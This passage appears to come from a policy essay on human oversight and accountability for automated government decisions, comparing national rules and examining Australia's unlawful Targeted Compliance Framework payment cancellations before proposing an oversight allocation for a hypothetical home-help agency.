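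Britain relaxed its version in the 2025 Act. An agency may now generally leave a significant decision to a machine if it tells the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, and so would apply to decisions about home help. A decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. In its guidance, the regulator, the ICO, expects human reviewers to weigh a recommendation and have the authority to reject it. But a person has to ask for human intervention under the Act, so in practice this right will usually lead to a review.

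The *AI Playbook*, which the Government Digital Service published in 2025, tells civil servants to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Where nobody can check each reply, as with a chatbot, the team must have fully tested the product before launch and must give users a way to report bad answers. The *Playbook* does not specify who attends the tests. The separate Service Standard covers research with users, and it no longer requires a test with the minister.

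In the United States, a similar exemption may be emerging for federal hiring. M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact, and it says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. Under this guidance, a hiring use will generally not count as high-impact if it has independent human review, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

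The two positions are compatible in theory. If a recruiter judges each applicant independently, the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. But the recruiting professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often disagreed with the AI and still passed on its discrimination. An agency that assumes its reviewers are independent avoids the testing, training and monitoring that could have shown whether they are. The AI Act has its own exemption for systems that only prepare or check human work and pose no significant risk, but it doesn't apply if the system profiles people. It would be safer to test whether reviewers catch planted errors before granting an exemption.

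### Canada's impact levels and its silent register

Canada's directive dates from 2019 and covers more than the American or European rules on AI. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and it lists rules-based systems among the techniques it covers. So a Canadian agency couldn't leave out Pryor's points table by arguing that it wasn't AI.

The directive also requires the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or someone the department's head names instead, to ensure that the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch. This questionnaire rates the system's impact from level I (little or none) to level IV (very high). Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without an official's direct involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department's head must approve a level III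 system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The level therefore determines whether a system may decide alone, which is allowed at level II but not at level III. The effects at level II are likely to be reversible and short-term, while those at level III are hard to reverse and continuing. A department could argue that a home-help award belongs at level II, because a review can raise Pryor's hours from three to nine. She could answer that it belongs at level III, because a review can't give back the mornings she spent in bed while she waited.

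Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias. For systems at level II and above, it must also have qualified experts review the system and must publish the review or a plain-language summary. Level IV systems need at least two such reviews. The reviewers may be academics, specialists from another government body or contractors. They could find that a points table gives too little weight to falls, but they would probably miss the fault in the washing question.

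The human-decision rule also has a weakness. The delegate who made the final decision on Pryor's claim hadn't seen the notes, but the delegate's click would still satisfy the rule.

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) covers all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About 86% of the systems are for government staff, so how officials use the outputs matters a great deal. Each entry lists details such as the system's users, capabilities, data sources, developer and results. The fields the paper describes don't include one for the official who may disagree with the system, so they don't show how departments put that part of the rules into practice.

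One entry describes Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry gives almost no information about how officers review its matches, and doesn't make clear whether a flag is advice or automatically leads to a search. Another entry describes software that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but not what happens to documents it can't verify. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures.

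Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa applications, doesn't appear by name. The researchers couldn't establish whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a published assessment. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions about people.

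Das and colleagues studied the register and didn't observe the officers. A border officer may be well trained and have a clear right to ignore a flag, even though the entry mentions neither. But the omission matters to a traveller who wants to contest a search, because she can't find out whether the officer had a choice.

### Australia's officials and owners

Australia's current AI policy defines more roles than most such policies. Every agency it covers must designate an accountable official, who answers for how the agency carries out the policy. Uses of AI above a threshold of cost, risk or public effect also need an accountable use-case owner, an entry in an internal register and an impact assessment. An ombudsman asking about a chatbot should therefore be able to find out who must explain it.

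That is close to the accountable owner in Pryor's agency, but the owner answers for the use as a whole. The policy doesn't require her to have watched anyone try the system, and it doesn't give her or the delegate the power to replace an output. Whether a delegate can replace an output depends on the law governing each benefit. The policy also covers AI, so it may not apply to a system like the home-care algorithm, which the responsible department describes as rule-based.

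### Who is in breach when an official misses an error

Suppose all seven texts applied to Pryor's claim, and her delegate had the caseworker's notes open and plenty of time to read them. The delegate also had the training, the authority and a field for entering another class, but approved class 2.

No one appears to have broken a rule. The American agency provided suitable oversight. The European one assigned a competent person and supported her. In Canada a human made the final decision, and in Australia the system has an owner. The delegate's involvement was probably meaningful enough to take the decision outside the special restrictions on automated decisions in the GDPR and its British version. These rules regulate whether an official *can* overrule an output, but they don't make her or anyone else accountable if she fails to overrule one when she should.

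Ordinary administrative law may fill some of the gap. A court can set aside a decision that ignored relevant evidence, and a manager can discipline a careless official. But somebody usually has to notice the error before either can happen, and Pryor doesn't know about the second adult on her file.

The vagueness has a reasonable defence. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's memos have to work for everything from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Central rule-makers can't know which official sees the caseworker's notes in each of hundreds of programmes, and a job title that suits one agency may not exist in the next. Naming the wrong post could give the power to someone who never sees a claim.

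That justifies letting the agency choose the person, but not letting it skip the choice. M-25-21 shows how a general rule can handle this, because it requires a signature from whoever accepts the risk without dictating who that is. OMB could similarly add two questions to its nine: which official watched members of the public attempt the task, and which position has the authority to replace an output before the decision takes effect. Many agencies would have to answer "none" to at least one, and an auditor could then ask why.

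The omission is easy to overlook because the requirements are split between different sets of rules. Standards for digital services cover research with users, while AI and data-protection rules cover oversight of the output. A service team can satisfy the first and a compliance team the second without ever meeting. If the researchers learn that people like Marsh leave out their bad mornings, neither set requires anyone to tell the delegates, who could then ask about them.

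## How responsibility for errors gets lost, and ways to assign it

Joan Pryor gets three hours of home help a week, which is six too few. The caseworker, the delegate, the service owner and the agency that kept the outdated household record each had a part in the error. If her neighbour asked the home-help agency who was responsible, anyone there could truthfully say they were only partly responsible.

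### Three failures and a test to tell them apart

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of *many hands*, in which many officials contribute to a result and none of them answers for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so it seems unfair to blame either of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the blame falls on the person nearest to the failure, who had little control over it. In her comparison, the human operator takes the impact and protects the system, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

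These failures differ in whether the people involved could have prevented the error by taking reasonable care and pooling their knowledge and powers, and in who, if anyone, has to answer for it.

| | Nobody answers | Someone who could not have prevented it takes the blame | Someone who could have prevented it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care could have prevented it | Many hands | Moral crumple zone | Responsibility is where it belongs |
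| Reasonable care could not have prevented it | Responsibility gap | Moral crumple zone | Impossible |

Applying the test requires deciding what a particular person could have prevented. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. She needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over her own behaviour (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An official who lacked any of the first three has an excuse, but one who had all three and didn't care should be held responsible. "Knowledge" also has to include whatever she would have learned by doing her job, because otherwise officials could avoid blame by failing to inquire.

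By this test, Pryor's case is a problem of many hands, because the service owner, the caseworker and the delegate together could have prevented the error. If a newspaper named the delegate, who never saw the caseworker's notes, she would be in a moral crumple zone.

It is harder to argue that there is a responsibility gap in her claim. Suppose a language model summarises 10,000 telephone calls correctly and then wrongly writes that Pryor "manages washing independently". Nobody could have predicted that sentence, but the agency could have known that such models sometimes invent things, and someone chose to use one without a check. That person can answer for the choice, even if it would be harsh to blame them for every sentence. The gap is then limited to kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect, and it almost disappears for fixed rules in code, which people wrote line by line.

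### How "must" became "may" in the law but not in the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) consists of rules and the software that applies them. Under it, job seekers can lose income support if they miss appointments or other required tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. A second agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Private employment service providers set most of the tasks and record failures. After repeated failures, a job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone", where a third failure can cost them four weeks' payment and means they have to reapply.

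Until 8 April 2022, the law required a delegate to cancel the payment at that point unless the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may" from that date, so a delegate who found no excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as a delegate recorded a failure without an excuse, and delegates didn't consider whether it should be cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful.

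The 985 cancellations affected 964 people before DEWR's secretary paused them on 4 July 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average only 16% of the people using the employment service. All 985 cancellations involved a human, because a delegate had investigated each failure. The delegate decided whether there was an excuse but had no opportunity to decide whether to cancel.

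The law and the software diverged while DEWR was preparing the bill. DEWR officials believed the new wording would only bring the law closer to existing practice. The policy team thought the legal team understood how the automated process worked. The legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and did not itself consider how the wording would affect automatic cancellations.

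Services Australia came closest to preventing the error. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and said it understood that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. The bill was large and the agencies were preparing it quickly. It went to Parliament a month later.

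| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR's policy team | The software cancelled payments automatically | Briefed the lawyers and asked for a software change |
| DEWR's legal team | The new wording gave delegates a choice | Asked how delegates would make it |
| Services Australia's reviewers of the bill | How cancellations worked, and that "must" was going | Insisted on a reasoned answer in writing |
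| Delegates | Payments stopped once they recorded a failure | Told a manager, if anyone had explained the new choice to them |
| Quality checkers in both agencies | What the procedures said | Compared the procedures with the new law |

The quality checkers could not find the error because they shared the assumption behind it. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

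A single test case would probably have exposed the problem. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. If DEWR had asked a delegate to record that failure, decide that the job seeker had no excuse and keep the payment going, she would have been unable to do all three.

This was a problem of many hands, at least until September 2023. It was not a responsibility gap, because the software did what programmers had told it to do and reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In September, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the problem with the cancellations. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September, but he concluded that the draft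 advice gave it enough knowledge to act without delay. From March, the failure was no longer a problem of many hands, because one department had both the knowledge and the power to stop the cancellations. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, each month of delay added about 37.

### What happened to the warnings, and who bore the cost

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from Australian welfare recipients, cited the scheme as an example of what can go wrong "where concerns are suppressed", a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes. The warning from Services Australia was not suppressed, but DEWR's reply sounded reassuring and nobody pursued the question. Whistleblower protection would help with suppressed concerns but not with this problem, which calls for a written record of who answered the warning and why the answer was good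 enough.

Warnings also came from outside government. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, said her organisation had written repeatedly to successive ministers about the TCF, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Green Left is a campaigning newspaper, but the Ombudsman also found that advocacy groups had consistently raised the risks of automation.

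The Ombudsman held the two agencies responsible rather than the delegates, though he recommended annual training for staff who make such decisions. Training is sensible, but even a delegate who understood the new law perfectly would still have had software that cancelled the payment.

Job seekers came closer to being a moral crumple zone, although Elish's term is about operators. Before they could enter the Penalty Zone, Services Australia assessed whether they were able to meet their requirements. In three months of 2024, it found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed were not, and they had already collected demerits for tasks they couldn't manage. In 60% of these cases, the main reason was information that the job seeker had only just disclosed, so providers were not always careless. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' records were often sparse, so the result depended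 heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves.

The same people then had to do much of the work of correcting the error. DEWR reviewed the cancellations itself and offered compensation only where it thought a lawful decision would have left the payment in place. Anyone who disagreed had to supply information about events up to three years earlier. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about $873,000 in total, an average of roughly $1,445. To recover further losses, such as the cost of a loan, they had to make another claim.

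The DEWR *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) describes some of the Ombudsman's recommendations as "a shared responsibility" with Services Australia. That is accurate, but the error arose because the two agencies shared responsibility for the same change. The protocol they have since written is a more useful response because it sets out what each agency must do when the law changes.

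### Evidence and approval before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by automation. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.

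Wilson, Swana and colleagues make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing* (2026). They want anyone who uses it to say what effect the human has and to provide evidence. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and gained accuracy when it wasn't.

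Wilson and colleagues' question applies to DEWR's plans for the TCF. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised to make human decision-makers a key part of decisions to reduce or cancel payments. Human delegates were already part of the process, so their presence alone will change nothing. More importantly, DEWR promised that they will consider circumstances such as family violence or a risk of homelessness before a payment stops. To keep that promise, DEWR has to give delegates a way to refuse a reduction or cancellation.

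Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. It would then publish the justification and could use the tool only after public review and approval.

Approval when the TCF began in 2018 would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations, because the law still said "must". DEWR would have needed to apply again when the wording changed. At that point there was something like a public review, in which advocacy groups warned a parliamentary inquiry about automation. Parliament responded by requiring DEWR's secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards on issues such as natural justice and bias, but set no deadline. DEWR drafted a framework, then postponed it after the Robodebt report to keep it consistent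 with government-wide work on automation. In late October 2026, DEWR was still considering comments on a draft. Public scrutiny had identified the right danger, but the system kept running for years without the required framework. Green's approval would therefore need an expiry date, and should lapse whenever the law or the software changes.

It's also unclear how much evidence should be enough. Green wants proof that the oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. The chatbot in the Los Angeles trial made caseworkers more accurate, but they usually failed to correct its wrong suggestions. An agency would therefore have to give up a helpful tool because the oversight didn't work. It would be better to let the agency use such a tool as long as it finds a safeguard other than the caseworkers.

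### Overseers with different powers

One person at a screen can't catch every kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs, as a delegate can. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and can redesign the system or the work around it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, and can order changes. An agency must explicitly assign people to these roles and train them. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates moral crumple zones.

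The TCF's delegates, software testers and lawyers already formed something like all three layers, but they failed together because they relied on the same belief about the law. Suppose each layer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they all miss the same errors, 20% do. So an agency gains little from another layer that checks the software against the same specification. At least one layer should start from the law, and another from what claimants say about their lives.

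Overseers also need a job they can do well. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, make a real contribution to the result and have contact with other overseers.

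Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce advice for designing screens. The workshops explored people's experience and needs, but did not show that a new design catches more errors. Some participants also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, and a delegate who concentrated on easy and enjoyable claims would neglect people like Pryor.

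Still, some of the advice has support from elsewhere. Services Australia overturned 27% of the 18,170 serious failures that providers reported over about two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended telling providers about overturned decisions so that they could learn from them. Delegates need the same feedback, enough time, and the authority to act on what they notice. For the TCF, authority mattered most, because even with more time, delegates would have had no way to keep a payment going.

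### The named owner as scapegoat

Critics can argue that appointing a single accountable owner merely creates a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The appointment seems an obvious remedy when responsibility is spread across many people, but after a failure the agency would dismiss the owner and leave the software, budget and deadlines unchanged. Able officials would foresee this and refuse the post, and frightened ones would hide errors.

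An agency can reduce this danger by asking, before anything goes wrong, whether the service owner would have the knowledge and power to prevent each likely kind of error. If she can't delay a launch, someone else must answer for launching too early. Naming an owner shouldn't excuse anyone else from their own duties.

The owner must also be able to refer questions about errors to her superiors. Suppose she asks for two more delegates in March, and the agency head refuses in writing. In June, delegates miss errors because they have too many claims. The owner still has to explain what happened, but she can cite the refusal, which the agency head then has to explain. Without that record, she would take the blame for his decision. The agency should also treat an owner who reports a fault and pauses the system better than one who waits for somebody else to find it, because otherwise owners are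 safer staying silent.

The TCF shows that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. In law, a decision by DEWR's computer counts as the secretary's own, so someone was always responsible. But the secretary runs a department and isn't closely involved with the software, and the person in the post changes. By August 2026 the secretary was Simon Duggan. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he said that paused powers would resume only once he was satisfied that the decisions and IT systems would work lawfully. Two resumed on 26 October, and the power used for the 985 cancellations is due to resume in early 2027. If it fails again, a parliamentary committee can ask Duggan what satisfied him, which is much more useful than asking who is responsible for the TCF.

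None of this will stop a minister under public pressure from quickly blaming an official, but a good record at least gives that official evidence to show the next inquiry.

### An allocation for the home-help agency

The allocation below is an illustration for Pryor's invented agency, which approves 1,200 claims a month without changing the class. No government has tested this allocation.

| Duty | Who has it | What they can do | What the agency logs |
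|---|---|---|---|
| Watch citizens try the system | Service owner and head of operations | Change the form; delay the launch | Who watched and what went wrong |
| Sign the launch | Head of operations | Approve, delay or refuse | Known failures, and reasons for accepting them |
| Override one class | Delegate | Enter another class, or hold the claim to check a fact | Both classes, the data on her screen and her workload that day |
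| Recheck samples | Quality lead, who reports to the agency head | Telephone claimants and have claims reopened | Results for 60 approvals and 20 overrides a month |
| Stop the system | Service owner or quality lead | Suspend it for all new claims | Time, reason and who allowed the restart |
| Check each change in the law | A lawyer and a programmer together | Block a software release | Test claims written from the new law |
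| Report and repair faults | Vendor | Correct the code after telling the agency | Date of discovery, date of report and software version |

The service owner remains accountable and can stop the system. The quality lead can also stop it, because the owner has an interest in keeping it running. Only the agency head can restart it. While it is off, delegates assess the most urgent claims by hand.

The agency also decides in advance that the quality lead must stop the system if she finds seven or more wrong classes among the 60 approvals. If 5% of approved classes are normally wrong, chance would produce a false alarm in about 3% of months. If a new fault raised the error rate to 15%, she would have about an 82% chance of stopping the system in the first month.

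The service owner then has to check that the stop worked, both in the calculation and in the letters sent to people. After DEWR's secretary paused another kind of cancellation in September 2024, the system cancelled payments for 45 more people. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened a kind of cancellation paused seven months earlier.

The contract requires the vendor to report any known fault within one working day, including faults that other customers discover. The vendor must also keep every version of the software so that the agency can rerun old claims, and it can't change the points without written approval.

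Any staff member can log a warning. The service owner must answer it in writing, with reasons, within ten working days. If she rejects it, the warning goes to the quality lead. Under this rule, a reply like DEWR's to Services Australia would have left a document that someone else had to read.

### One wrong class, and where it could still get through

Suppose Pryor applies under these arrangements. The service owner has watched Edwin Marsh try the system and changed the washing question, so Pryor can now answer "on some days". But the household record still lists her husband, so the system puts her in class 3, with six hours a week, when she should be in class 4, with nine.

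If all goes well, the delegate's screen shows "two adults in household" beside the caseworker's note, "widowed in spring". She enters class 4 and asks the other agency to correct its record. The quality lead notices several similar overrides that month, and the service owner changes the form so that it asks all claimants who else lives in their household.

Now suppose the caseworker forgot to write down that Pryor was widowed. The delegate sees nothing wrong and approves class 3. The quality lead rechecks 60 of the 1,200 approvals, so she has only a 5% chance of picking Pryor's. If the same fault affects 2% of approved claims, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one in a month, and about 97% over three months. Sampling therefore protects future claimants much better than it protects Pryor. After three months, Pryor has missed about 39 hours of help, and she gets the right class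 then only if the agency uses its log to find everyone whose award relied on the same household data.

The delegate might also have both facts on her screen and miss the contradiction because she has forty claims to finish. The log therefore has to record her workload as well as what was on her screen. Otherwise, every missed error would look like carelessness, and the agency's own records would make her a moral crumple zone.

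The arrangement could still fail as the TCF did, through a belief everyone shares. If the caseworker, the delegate and the quality lead all assume another agency's household record is right, none of them will ask Pryor about it. The lead could phone her, discuss washing and falls at length, and still copy the second adult from the file. To guard against this, the agency should print the household details in the notice, so that Pryor can see her husband is still on her file. This would work only if she read the notice, realised the mistake affects her hours, and told someone.
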